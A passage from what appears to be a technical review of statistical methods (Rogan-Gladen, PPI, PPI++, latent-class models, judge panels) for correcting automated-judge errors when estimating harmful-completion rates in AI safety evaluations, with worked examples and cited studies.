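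Var(θ) = θ(1 − θ)/m + λ²·p(1 − p)·(1/m + 1/n) − 2λ·θ(1 − θ)J/m.

The first term is the variance of the human-only estimate, the second is noise from the judge's labels, and the third is the reduction in variance from their agreement with the human labels. θ(1 − θ)J is the covariance of the two labels. Both labels are positive with probability θ·q1, compared with θ·p if they were independent. The difference is θ(q1 − p), which equals θ(1 − θ)J.

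As a function of λ, the variance is a parabola. Its lowest point is at

λ* = θ(1 − θ)J / [ (1 + m/n)·p(1 − p) ].

If the judge is useless, J is zero, so λ* is also zero and PPI++ uses only the human labels. If the judge is worse than chance, λ* is negative. A negative λ* is harmless when the target is an average, but the published PPI++ software keeps λ between 0 and 1.

In the example, the numerator is 0.0475 × 0.76 = 0.0361, and the denominator, with p taken from the calibration set, is 1.053 × 0.0719 = 0.0757. So λ is about 0.48, and the estimate is 5.0% + 0.48 × 0.4 points, or 5.2%.

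Chen and colleagues derive an identity that explains the 0.48 weight. In the calibration set, 20 of 39 flagged completions are harmful (51%), compared with 5 of 461 unflagged ones (1%). A flagged completion is therefore 50 percentage points more likely to be harmful than an unflagged one, so each surplus flag should count as half a harmful completion. Dividing by 1 + m/n lowers the weight slightly, because the flagged rate in the judge-only set is also an estimate.

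A parabola is symmetric about its lowest point, so PPI is more precise than the human labels alone only if λ* is above one half. Song and colleagues give the same condition in terms of variances. The judge in the example has a λ* of 0.48, so plain PPI is slightly less precise than ignoring the judge. An evaluator who knows only that PPI is valid with any judge could easily miss this loss of precision.

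With the best weight, the variance is

θ(1 − θ)/m × [ 1 − ρ² / (1 + m/n) ],

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. In the example ρ is 0.62, so the judge's labels reduce the variance by 36%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the weighting in a simulation with 10,000 unlabelled points. They drew true values from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and made predictions by adding noise to those values with a standard deviation of 0.1, 1 or 2. For these noise levels, the formula gives a best λ of about 0.99, 0.5 and 0.2, respectively. PPI++ performed like PPI with the least noise and like the human-only estimate with the most, and it clearly beat both at the middle level. On real data with a very accurate galaxy classifier, PPI and PPI++ were almost indistinguishable.

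Evaluators have to estimate the best λ, usually from the same human labels. Doing so does no harm in large samples but can cancel the benefit in small ones. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ beats the human-only estimate only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(m − 2), which is 0.21 for 25 labels and 0.10 for 100. These thresholds are only a rough guide for rare behaviors, because yes/no labels for them are far from normally distributed. Xu and Sun (2026) write in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* that the gains from PPI++ are often small or negligible in practice.

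### The ranking in large samples

The Rogan-Gladen estimate also fits the PPI++ formula, with λ equal to 1/J, if the calibration set is a random sample of the completions under test. The flagged-rate equation holds exactly within the calibration set when it uses the error rates measured there, so that set's flagged rate of 7.8% gives (0.078 + 0.96 − 1)/0.76 = 0.05, the human rate. The Rogan-Gladen estimate uses the judge-only set's 8.2% instead, so it equals the human rate plus 1/J times the gap between the two flagged rates.

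| Estimate | Weight on the gap (λ) | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 0 | 5.0% |
| PPI++ | 0.48 | 5.2% |
| PPI | 1 | 5.4% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1/J = 1.32 | 5.5% |

The best weight, λ*, is below 1 for any imperfect judge, and 1/J is above 1 if that judge beats chance. Rogan-Gladen therefore lies higher on the parabola than PPI. It lies even higher when the judge is weaker, because λ* falls and 1/J grows. In large samples, the human-only estimate never beats PPI++, but it can beat either PPI or Rogan-Gladen.

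Chen and colleagues give a more general proof of this ordering and add two methods to it. With yes/no labels and large samples, PPI++ with the best λ has the same variance as maximum likelihood and an estimator built from the efficient influence function. All three have lower variance than PPI, which has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. This explains why maximum likelihood without bounds also gave 5.2% in the example.

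An influence function measures how much a single completion moves an estimate. If a few completions can move it a lot, the estimate varies more from sample to sample, and the variance of the influence function determines the variance of the estimate. For a given kind of data, one influence function has the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimate can achieve without further assumptions, and statisticians call it efficient. For behavior rates it is

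μ − θ + (R/π)(Y − μ).

Y is the human label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. R is 1 if the completion has a human label and 0 if not, and π is the share of completions that have one, here 5%. μ is the probability that a completion is harmful given the judge's label, so 0.51 for a flagged completion and 0.01 for an unflagged one. A flagged completion in the judge-only set has an influence of about 0.46. A harmful completion in the calibration set that the judge missed has an influence of nearly 20, about 40 times as much, because only 1 in 20 completions has a human label and each labeled one therefore stands for 20.

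In the calibration set, 20 of the 39 flagged completions were harmful, as were 5 of the 461 unflagged ones. The matching estimator applies these rates to all 10,000 completions. The judge flagged 818, of which about 419 should be harmful, and left 9,182 unflagged, of which about 100 should be harmful. The total is 519, or 5.2%. PPI in effect sets μ to 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag, which is correct only for a perfect judge.

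### Simulations and Arena votes

The proofs concern large samples, so Chen and colleagues also ran simulations with small ones. Each run had 2,000 completions, of which about 20, 100 or 200 had human labels. The true rate ranged from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity were each 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. Chen and colleagues repeated every combination 1,000 times and computed 90% confidence intervals.

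When sensitivity and specificity were equal, all the corrected estimates had coverage near or above the target, but their interval widths differed greatly. PPI++ and the efficient estimator typically gave intervals 35–55% narrower than PPI. Rogan-Gladen intervals were 3 to 15 times as wide as those from PPI++ and the efficient estimator, depending on the share of human labels, and about 10 times as wide when sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6. The Rogan-Gladen estimate was also noticeably biased with only 20 human labels. A set of 20 may contain about three positive completions, in which case the measured sensitivity is typically off by 0.3.

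The same team then used Chatbot Arena votes on three pairs of models, each including Claude Opus 4. They asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, to predict which answer the human voter had preferred. They used a random 10% of the votes for calibration, which was only 41 to 49 human labels, and repeated the split 1,000 times.

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval, in points | Coverage |
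|---|---|---|
| PPI++, maximum likelihood, efficient estimator | 27–30 | close to 90% |
| PPI | 35–44 | slightly above 90% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76–96 | 100% |

A win rate can only lie between 0 and 100%, so an interval 76 points wide is nearly useless. The naive estimate was worse in another way, because its interval never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair.

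However, these judges were very weak. Youden's J, measured on one calibration set per combination, was 0.14 in three of the six combinations and 0.46 in the best, compared with 0.76 for the judge in the running example. Predicting a stranger's taste is harder than recognising harmful help. Dividing by 0.14 would make any estimate very unreliable. The simulated judges were weak too, with a J between 0.2 and 0.6.

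Both comparisons also omit the human-only estimate. The usual formula for a proportion gives a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide from 41 to 49 human votes alone, no wider than the PPI++ intervals. In the simulations, a judge with a J of 0.2 can reduce the variance of the human-only estimate by at most 4%. Most of PPI++'s advantage over Rogan-Gladen in these tests therefore comes from giving a poor judge almost no weight, and an evaluator could have gained nearly all of that advantage by using only the human labels. In the conference version of the paper, Chen and colleagues say the calibration-based approach is "often, though not always" more reliable for the same number of human labels.

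### Graded scores instead of yes or no

A better judge would help, and so would keeping more of the judge's output. Reducing that output to yes or no groups blatant cases with borderline ones. Many judges can return a rating, and evaluators can also calculate a score from a language model's probabilities for its next word. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) describes a judge that compares two answers and chooses among three verdicts. The judge's score comes from the model's probabilities for the three verdict words, rescaled to add up to one. The score is averaged over both orders of the answers because the order can change the verdict.

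Suppose the judge in the example had marked each decision as clear or doubtful, and that the calibration set divided like this:

| Judge's decision | Completions | Harmful by human label | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, clear | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| Flagged, doubtful | 21 | 4 | 19% |
| Unflagged, doubtful | 41 | 4 | 10% |
| Unflagged, clear | 420 | 1 | 0.2% |

The totals for flagged and unflagged completions are the same as before, but the share of harmful completions varies far more across the four groups than it did across the two. Averaging these shares, weighted by each group's size among all 10,000 completions, would give an estimate with 57% less variance than the human-only estimate in large samples, compared with 36% less using the yes/no labels. Shen and colleagues also use the judge's confidence, estimating separate error rates for different confidence levels.

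PPI++ can use scores directly, but it multiplies them all by the same λ. This loses nothing when there are two possible labels, because a straight line can pass through any two points. With more than two, the probability of harm may not rise in a straight line with the score. In the table, most of the increase comes at the last step, from 19% to 89%, so if a judge scored these groups 1 to 4, using the same λ for every score would overstate the increases at the earlier steps.

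Chen and colleagues simulated this problem with a judge that sorts answers into categories 1, 2 and 3. The true average quality was 1 in the first category, 2 in the second, and a value they varied from 3 to 9 in the third. When that value was 3, the relation between category and true average quality was a straight line, and all the corrected methods gave equally wide intervals. As the value increased, every corrected method kept its coverage, but PPI and PPI++ had wider intervals than an estimator that learned a separate average for each category or fitted a flexible curve. Rogan-Gladen and maximum likelihood have no direct counterpart here without further assumptions about how scores relate to true quality.

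Xu and Sun describe an extreme case where the judge's score is high when the true value is either very high or very low. The correlation between the two is zero, so PPI++ sets λ to zero and discards the scores, even though they contain information about the true value. Using the scores only for the upper half of the data, where they rise with the true value, reduces the variance by up to 16%. A judge that rated both blatant harm and emphatic refusals as "extreme" would cause the same problem.

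The usual remedy is to recalibrate the scores before averaging, using the human labels to turn each score into a probability of harm. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tests several ways to do this, including curves that may bend but never fall as the score rises. In simulations with distorted scores, these methods gave more precise estimates than PPI. Plain PPI would be efficient if a judge's scores were already accurate probabilities. The curve has to be fitted to the human labels, though, and 25 harmful completions are enough for only a simple one. The 89% in the table is based on 18 completions.

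### Separate labels for every model

The judge's average error depends on the model under test, even when its sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model. On a model with a true rate of 10%, the judge in the example would have an average error of 1.6 points instead of 2.8. A correction measured on one model is therefore wrong for another, and PPI needs a new calibration set for each model.

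Pooling the labels does not solve this. If evaluators subtract the average error across both models, 2.2 points, from each flagged rate, the gap between the models stays at the uncorrected 3.8 points instead of the true 5. Mozer shows that in a randomised experiment with two arms, a pooled correction leaves a bias in the comparison equal to the difference between the arms' average errors, and that more labels do not shrink it. The remedy is to correct each arm, or here each model, separately.

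Fiedler asks whether PPI++ could still work with labels from one model, C, and only judge labels from another, A. If the judge's error rates are the same on both, the PPI++ formula gives on average

θ(C) + λ·J·[ θ(A) − θ(C) ].

This equals θ(A) only if λ is 1/J, which makes PPI++ the same as the Rogan-Gladen estimate. If the true rates are 5% for C and 10% for A, PPI++ with a λ of 0.48 would estimate A's rate at 6.8%, and PPI would estimate it at 8.8%. λ must now be chosen to remove bias as well as to reduce variance, so PPI++ keeps its advantage in precision only when evaluators collect human labels for every model they test.

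Labeling each model's answers separately quickly becomes expensive. At 500 labels per model, comparing ten models takes 5,000 human labels, while an evaluator who trusts the judge's error rates to be the same for every model could use 500. One dataset of question-answering systems does have separate labels, with 300 human-graded answers for each of ten models. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) reuses this dataset and adds about 3,300 yes/no grades per model from Google's Gemini Pro.

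## The case for relying on human labels, and how sound those labels are

Both corrections start from a random sample of human-labelled completions, which can be used to estimate the behavior rate without the judge. Sceptics therefore ask what the judge adds. In the example, only PPI++ gives a more precise estimate than the 500 human labels alone.

The human-only estimate also needs no assumptions about the judge. Its confidence interval can be calculated exactly from the binomial distribution, and this interval keeps its coverage at any sample size. For 25 harmful completions out of 500, the 95% interval is about 3.3% to 7.3%. The corrected estimates rely on large-sample approximations, which are least accurate when a behavior is rare. Building and checking a judge also takes time that an evaluator could spend on labelling.

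### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculate the most that a judge can add, expressed as the factor by which it effectively multiplies the number of human labels. With a factor of 2, 500 human labels and a judge give the same precision as 1,000 human labels alone.

For yes/no labels, this factor is at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. PPI++ with the best weight reaches this limit when there are unlimited completions labelled only by the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased estimator can do better if evaluators choose completions for human labelling at random and treat the judge as a black box.

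Their main theorem covers judges that are no better than the model they grade. It assumes the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds at its task. Under this assumption, ρ² is at most one half, so the factor is at most 2. In a safety evaluation, where success means a harmless response, the assumption requires the judge to make at least as many errors as the model gives harmful responses.

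Suppose 500 of 10,000 completions are harmful and the judge makes 500 errors. At best, it catches all 500 harmful completions and adds 500 false flags, so half of its flags are wrong, which limits ρ² to 0.47 and the factor to 1.9. If it instead misses 250 harmful completions and adds 250 false flags, the factor falls to 1.3.

The judge in the example narrowly fails to meet the premise, because it made 24 errors on a set with 25 harmful completions. Dorner and colleagues also prove a more general limit for better judges. If a judge makes ε times as many errors as the model has failures, and ε is at most 1, the factor is at most 2/ε. A judge could therefore cut human labelling tenfold only if it made at most one error for every five failures. For a model that fails on 1% of requests, the judge would need to be at least 99.8% accurate.

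The same team calculated the factor on three existing benchmarks:

- **MMLU** is a multiple-choice exam for language models. The judge answered the questions itself, and its answers replaced the official key. The factor exceeded two only when leading models of mid-2024 judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model.
- **MT-Bench** has human experts choose between chatbot answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it.
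- **TruthfulQA** tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The factor stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

Letting the judge give probabilities instead of a single answer raised the factor on MMLU, but the factor stayed below two when Llama-3.1-405B judged Claude 3.5, a stronger model.

These experiments are a poor guide to safety evaluations. On MMLU, the judge graded by answering each question itself, so its grading depended on how well it could answer them. The models are also from 2023 and 2024. Judges have improved since then, but the theorem's result depends on how the judge's errors compare with the model's failures, so a better judge helps little if newer models also fail less often.

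### Is a refusal easier to spot?

Dorner and colleagues limit their argument to tasks where judging is about as hard as doing the task, and they say larger savings are possible when judging is much easier. Spotting a refusal seems to be such a case, because a judge does not need to know chemistry to see that a response declines to answer a chemistry question.

However, an easy task does not guarantee a large saving, because what matters is the number of errors relative to the number of failures. Suppose that a judge correctly recognises 97% of refusals and 97% of harmful answers. The formula for ρ gives these limits:

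| Share of requests that the model helps with | Judge errors per harmful completion | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.06 | 8.6 |
| 20% | 0.15 | 5.9 |
| 5% | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 3% | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 3.0 | 1.3 |

This judge is very useful when the model helps with half of the requests. When the model helps with 1% of them, the judge makes three errors for every harmful completion, and adding its labels helps only as much as collecting 30% more human labels. The theorem's premise therefore holds for rare behaviors but not for common ones, even with the same judge and task.

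Wan and colleagues published counts for 1,040 responses that can be used to check real judges. People found 48 successful attacks. Llama Guard 3 made 23 errors and the HarmBench classifier made 27, so the premise fails for both. Llama Guard 3's factor could be as high as 2.7, but the HarmBench classifier's limit is only 1.8 because it missed 21 of the 48 successes. OpenAI's Moderation tool made 80 errors and could add about 4% to the value of the human labels. A good safety classifier can thus exceed the factor of two, but at a behavior rate near 5% it is still far from replacing human labels.

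The theorem also assumes that evaluators collect new human labels for every model. Sharing one calibration set between models could save far more labeling, but Dorner and colleagues reject this because a judge's average error can vary widely between models.

### When Rogan-Gladen does worse than no judge

Lee and colleagues calculate when the Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than the human labels it uses, for a judge whose sensitivity and specificity both equal q. With an unlimited judge-only set, only the calibration terms of the variance formula remain. A random calibration set of m completions contains about θm harmful and (1 − θ)m harmless ones, so these terms become

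Var(Rogan-Gladen) ≈ q(1 − q) / [ m(2q − 1)² ].

The human-only variance is θ(1 − θ)/m. Rogan-Gladen is therefore at least as precise if

θ(1 − θ) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)².

For a judge that is 90% accurate, the right-hand side is 0.09/0.64, or 0.141. The left-hand side reaches this value at rates of about 17% and 83%, so the judge helps only between them. Other accuracies give these ranges:

| Sensitivity and specificity (equal) | Behavior rates at which Rogan-Gladen beats human labels alone |
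|---|---|
| 0.85 | none |
| 0.90 | 17% to 83% |
| 0.95 | 6% to 94% |
| 0.98 | 2% to 98% |
| 0.99 | 1% to 99% |

A judge with an accuracy below about 85.4% never helps. The lowest behavior rate at which a very accurate judge helps is close to the judge's error rate, so it is about 1% for a judge that errs 1% of the time. The premise of the factor-of-two theorem similarly compares the judge's errors with the number of cases to be found.

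These ranges apply to large calibration sets. For smaller ones, Lee and colleagues prove a stricter condition that accounts for random variation in the number of harmful completions. With 500 labels and a 95% probability level, the condition requires a behavior rate above about 6%, so their result does not cover a rate of 5%.

Feng and colleagues derive a similar condition for their certification test, which asks whether a failure rate is below a limit L. The test certifies more safe models than a test on human labels alone if

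J² > [ L²·q1(1 − q1)/θ + (1 − L)²·q0(1 − q0)/(1 − θ) ] / [ θ(1 − θ) ].

If the true rate equals the limit and the judge's sensitivity equals its specificity, this condition reduces to Lee and colleagues' condition. Feng and colleagues' version also covers judges with unequal error rates, like the one in the example. With θ and L both at 5%, the left-hand side is 0.58 for that judge and the right-hand side is 0.94, so the judge falls well short of meeting the condition.

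Safer models require more accurate judges. With a limit of 5%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs an accuracy of about 95.8% to be useful for a model with a true rate of 5%, and about 98.2% for a model with a true rate of 2%.

These conditions count against Rogan-Gladen, but not against using a judge in general. They do not apply to PPI++. Sceptics of PPI++ argue instead that the gain is often too small to justify the extra work.

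### When the judge flags nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a case in which no correction was possible. An AI agent takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, and an automated quality gate was supposed to fail conversations in which the agent made mistakes. In a batch of 100 test conversations, the gate failed none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

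When the flagged rate is zero, the numerator of the Rogan-Gladen formula is q0 − 1, which is zero or negative for any specificity. If evaluators measured the gate's error rates on the same conversations, its sensitivity would be 0 and its specificity 1, so J would be 0 and the formula would divide by zero. PPI and PPI++ would return the human-only estimate, because the flagged rate is zero in both sets.

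Zhang and colleagues conclude that when a gate flags nothing, its output can't be used to infer anything about the true rate. This holds when the gate's sensitivity is unknown or close to zero, but not in general. If a judge with a known sensitivity of 80% flagged none of 9,500 completions, the behavior rate would almost certainly be below 0.1%.

The language model behind the gate had flagged many of the problems, writing a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described faults in the shopping cart or the order confirmation step. The model's grading instructions had no category for such faults, so it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The gate did not use the grades anyway and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule.

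The zero was therefore mainly due to a design error, and a gate that used the notes might have produced a signal that evaluators could correct. But without the human review, nobody would have known that the zero needed correcting.

### Errors in the human labels

Human annotators make mistakes too. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently label 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, but the defect rate estimated from their labels alone would be 19% for one and 11% for the other. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. In 7 of the 8 disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect.

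Such errors also distort the judge's measured sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the judge in the example grades 10,000 completions, 500 of which are truly harmful. Its true sensitivity is 80% and its true specificity is 96%. The annotators miss 10% of the harmful completions and label 1% of the harmless ones as harmful, and their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's.

The annotators label 450 truly harmful completions and 95 harmless ones as harmful, or 545 in total. The judge flags 80% of the 450 and 4% of the 95, which is about 364. Its measured sensitivity is therefore 364/545, or 67%. The same calculation for other kinds of annotator error gives:

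| Annotators' errors | Human rate | Judge's measured sensitivity | Judge's measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 80% | 96.0% |
| Miss 10% of harmful completions | 4.5% | 80% | 95.6% |
| Wrongly label 1% of harmless completions | 6.0% | 68% | 96.0% |
| Both, unrelated to the judge's errors | 5.5% | 67% | 95.6% |
| Miss 10% of harmful completions, all of which the judge also misses | 4.5% | 89% | 96.0% |

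A 1% error rate on harmless completions has the largest effect because there are so many of them. Annotators' errors make the judge look less accurate than it is when they are unrelated to the judge's errors, and more accurate when annotators and the judge miss the same completions.

No correction removes these errors. Both Rogan-Gladen and PPI estimate the rate the annotators would have found if they had labelled every completion. In the fourth row, that rate is 5.5%, and both methods correct the flagged rate of 7.8% to 5.5% on average. More human labels narrow the interval around 5.5% but do not move it closer to 5.0%.

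The quality of the annotators therefore matters as much as their number. Dorner and colleagues note that their theorem also applies to crowdworkers, if expert labels are treated as the truth. Evaluators who use cheap human labels may need a smaller set of expert labels to correct them, as they would to correct an AI judge.

### Completions without a single correct label

Annotators sometimes disagree without either making a mistake. For example, a model may refuse to give instructions for something dangerous but still provide a general explanation that helps a little. Two careful annotators may disagree about whether this partial compliance is harmful. More training will not resolve their disagreement if the definition of harm does not cover such cases.

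*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls a labelling task indeterminate when an item can have more than one correct rating. It compares forced choice, where the annotator must pick one option, with response-set labelling, where the annotator can select every option that seems reasonable, so the answer can be "yes", "no" or "both".

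In their model, a forced-choice label depends on how the annotator understands the item, occasional lapses of attention, and how the annotator chooses when several options seem reasonable. Evaluators usually want to measure the first, but forced-choice labels mix it with the other two.

Suppose that 3% of completions are clearly harmful, 6% are partial compliance and 91% are clearly harmless. When annotators have to choose, they call partial compliance harmful one time in three. The same completions then have several defensible behavior rates:

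| What counts as harmful | Behavior rate |
|---|---|
| Only clear harm | 3% |
| Whatever a typical annotator picks under forced choice | 5% |
| Any completion that a reasonable annotator could call harmful | 9% |

A corrected rate based on forced-choice labels would be about 5%, but annotators who resolve doubtful cases differently could produce a different figure. The confidence interval, 3.1% to 6.9%, covers only sampling error, so it does not include the 9% that a stricter reading would give.

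Ambiguity also affects the judge's measured error rates. A judge that labeled every clear case correctly and always flagged partial compliance would disagree with the annotators on two thirds of the partial cases, giving it a measured false-positive rate of 4.2%. That is about the same rate as in the running example, even though this judge makes no mistakes and disagrees only because it applies a stricter definition.

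Guerdan and colleagues tested how this affects the choice of a judge. They used five commercial language models to rate toxicity on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments with many human ratings each. The judge chosen by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one chosen after accounting for indeterminacy. They also warn that PPI has the same problem, because it treats a single human rating per item as the truth.

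Evaluators can reduce the problem by writing a rule for partial compliance, or by giving it its own label and publishing the rate with and without it. When several people rate each item, evaluators can also count an item as harmful if at least a stated share of the raters label it harmful. Guerdan and colleagues describe the choice of this share as a policy decision. Someone has to make that decision before statistical correction can estimate the rate accurately.

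### Estimating errors without perfect labels

If evaluators can't treat either the annotators or the judge as correct, they can try to estimate the error rates of both. Latent-class models do this by treating the true label as an unobserved variable. Feng and colleagues suggest a similar approach for subjective tasks such as judging safety, where people often disagree.

The labels from the ordering agent illustrate the basic idea, assuming that neither annotator reports false defects. The first annotator found 8 of the 9 defective conversations that the second found, which suggests a sensitivity of 89%. The first annotator found 15 in total, so the true number of defective conversations should be about 15/0.89, or 17. The two annotators together found 16, so they probably missed only about one.

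This reasoning assumes the annotators miss defects independently. If some defects are so subtle that both tend to miss them, the true number could be much higher than 17, and the overlap between their labels would not reveal it.

Hui and Walter published a version in 1980 that also allows for false positives. It uses two imperfect tests on two populations with different disease rates. For AI evaluation, the tests could be an annotator and a judge, and the populations could be completions from two models. Each completion has one of four results: both flag it, only the annotator does, only the judge does, or neither does. The shares of these results add up to one, so each population gives three independent numbers, for a total of six. That matches the number of unknowns: two behavior rates, two sensitivities and two specificities. A single population would give only three numbers, which is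 too few to solve for five unknowns.

The method needs two assumptions besides different behavior rates. Each test must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations. The tests must also be conditionally independent, which means that among harmful completions, the judge is no more likely to miss one that the annotator missed, and likewise for false flags among harmless ones. If a1 and a0 are the annotator's sensitivity and specificity, the share of completions that both flag is then

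θ·a1·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − a0)(1 − q0).

The second assumption is doubtful for AI safety labels. Indirect or technical harm is hard for both people and language models to recognise, and evaluators often give both the same written definition. In the last row of the annotator-error table, the annotators and the judge miss the same 10% of harmful completions. A latent-class model would treat these completions as harmless, so it would estimate a rate of about 4.5% instead of 5% and a judge sensitivity of 89% instead of 80%. The model would fit the data almost perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the error.

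Latent-class models can help evaluators check how much their results depend on annotator errors, but evaluators still need a clear definition of the behavior and a careful expert review of some completions.

### Panels of judges

Another proposal is to replace human labels with the combined verdict of many automated judges. Running more models is much cheaper than hiring more annotators, and if the judges' errors were independent, a large panel could be very accurate even if each judge was mediocre. But Shen and colleagues note that common remedies such as combining several grading prompts do not explicitly model the uncertainty in the judge's labels.

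In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) measured how independent the judges in panels of LLMs are. They gave 32 language models three language-inference tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels for each item. A second set of 32 models rated the toxicity of 1,000 comments, each with at least 50 human ratings. The first set was worth only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes on language inference, and the second was worth 1.7 on toxicity.

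The usual formula for k equally correlated votes explains how this can happen:

effective votes = k / [ 1 + (k − 1)r ].

In this formula, r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With 32 judges, a correlation of 0.58 gives 1.7 effective votes. The formula approaches 1/r as the number of judges, k, grows, so adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise the number much above 1.7.

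Li and colleagues also compared the panel's vote shares with the full distribution of human opinion on each item. For toxicity, the panel came about as close to that distribution as 1.5 randomly chosen human ratings. Matching a single annotator on individual items may not be enough to replace one when estimating a rate, because a bias that the judges share persists over thousands of completions, whereas the individual quirks of randomly chosen annotators average out. Based on the published error figures, the panel's overall label shares on the three language-inference tasks differed from the human ones by about 11, about 5 and less than 1 percentage point. Labelling more items would not have reduced these gaps.

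Running the same model several times does not reliably produce independent votes. When Li and colleagues changed the order of the answer options, the new responses were usually more closely related to the other judges' responses than they would have been if the changes were independent. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges from six providers with differently worded instructions. On all four tasks, rewording changed verdicts by more than the judges' ordinary inconsistency. They also warn against counting models from one provider as separate evidence, because such models share training data and methods. Two of their four main claims did not hold once they grouped the judges by provider.

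Choosing different members can make a panel of judges more accurate. Li and colleagues compared panels of the five or seven most accurate judges with panels in which they had replaced one or two members. In all eight comparisons, some replacement made the panel both more accurate and more diverse. The most accurate models often made the same mistakes, so a weaker model that made different mistakes could be more useful. Finding these replacements required human labels for the items.

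*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about weak judges. It compared panels of the most accurate judges with full panels of 38 to 174 judges on four benchmarks of paired answers. After calibration on human-verified or otherwise known answers, the full panels usually gave better probability estimates. A judge that is right 30% of the time can be as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because an evaluator can reverse its votes. But the evaluator needs correct labels to know which judges' votes to reverse, and the study used half of each benchmark for calibration.

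## Whether judge error rates carry over between models, attacks and topics

Every correction described so far needs human labels, and evaluators rarely have enough of them to cover each new model. They would like to measure a judge's errors once and apply the result to the next model, a new set of attacks or another topic. This works only if the properties that the correction relies on are the same in the completions that people labelled and in those that only the judge labelled.

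### What each method assumes

Rogan-Gladen assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the calibration set and the test set. PPI assumes that the judge's average error is the same on both sets, and the human-only estimate assumes that the behavior rate is the same. Lee and colleagues consider Rogan-Gladen's assumption realistic because evaluators usually run the same judge with the same instructions on both sets. The behavior rate is more likely to differ between them, since evaluators often collect a calibration set in advance and keep using it while the completions under test change.

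A change in the behavior rate is enough to break PPI, even if the judge treats every kind of completion exactly as before. From the flagged-rate equation, the judge's average error is

p − θ = (1 − q0) − (1 − J)θ.

This error falls as θ rises. PPI subtracts the average error measured on the calibration set, where the rate was θ(cal), so its bias is −(1 − J)[θ − θ(cal)]. For the judge in the example, 1 − J is 0.24, so PPI misses 24% of any change in the rate.

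Suppose the evaluators calibrate this judge on the original model, with a true rate of 5%. They then test a safer version with a rate of 1%, and the original model under an attack that raises its rate to 40%. On average the methods would give:

| True rate | Flagged rate | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ (λ = 0.48) | Human-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 7.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
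| 40% | 34.4% | 40.0% | 31.6% | 17.8% | 5.0% |

PPI++ does worse than PPI here because it gives the judge's labels less weight. The lower weight makes the estimate more precise when the two sets match, but it also makes the estimate depend more on the old human labels.

Lee and colleagues simulated this kind of shift with the judge from their coverage tests, which has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. They fixed the test set's true accuracy at 50% and varied the calibration set's accuracy from 25% to 75%, with 1,000 test answers, 200 calibration answers and 10,000 runs per setting. Only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased throughout. The formula above gives PPI a bias of −10 points at a calibration accuracy of 25% and +10 points at 75%. The
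 judge's crossing point is 75%, where its errors cancel out in the calibration set, so PPI makes no correction and returns the naive estimate of 60%.

### How a judge's error rates can change

The simulated judge had the same error rates in both sets by design, but a real judge's error rates depend on how hard the completions are to classify. Suppose a judge catches 95% of blatantly harmful completions and 50% of borderline ones. If two thirds of a model's harmful completions are blatant, the judge's sensitivity is 80%. If only one third are, the same judge's sensitivity is 65%. Epidemiologists call this the spectrum effect. A test that works well on severe cases of a disease may miss many mild ones.

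Specificity can change in the same way. A judge can easily recognise a one-line refusal as harmless, but it may falsely flag a long answer that discusses a dangerous subject without giving any real help. Two models with the same behavior rate can differ in how often they produce such answers, and an attack can make those answers more common.

Fiedler derives the bias that results when evaluators use error rates from one model to correct another:

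bias = [ θ·Δq1 − (1 − θ)·Δq0 ] / J.

Here Δq1 and Δq0 are the judge's true sensitivity and specificity on the new model minus the borrowed values, and J is calculated from the borrowed values. If the sensitivity in the example is really 65% instead of 80%, the corrected rate averages 4.0% instead of 5%. If the specificity is really 94% instead of 96%, the corrected rate averages 7.5%. As with wrong bounds on the error rates, mistakes about the specificity matter most when a behavior is rare.

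### Measured error rates of safety judges

The AI safety organisation FAR.AI tests how well commercial models resist jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model help with requests it should refuse. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, checked their judge against 600 human labels. The judge consists of three graders, run on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, that score how far a response complies, whether it is relevant, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. A response counts as a success for the attacker only if all three scores pass their cutoffs, which tends to prevent false flags but cause more misses.

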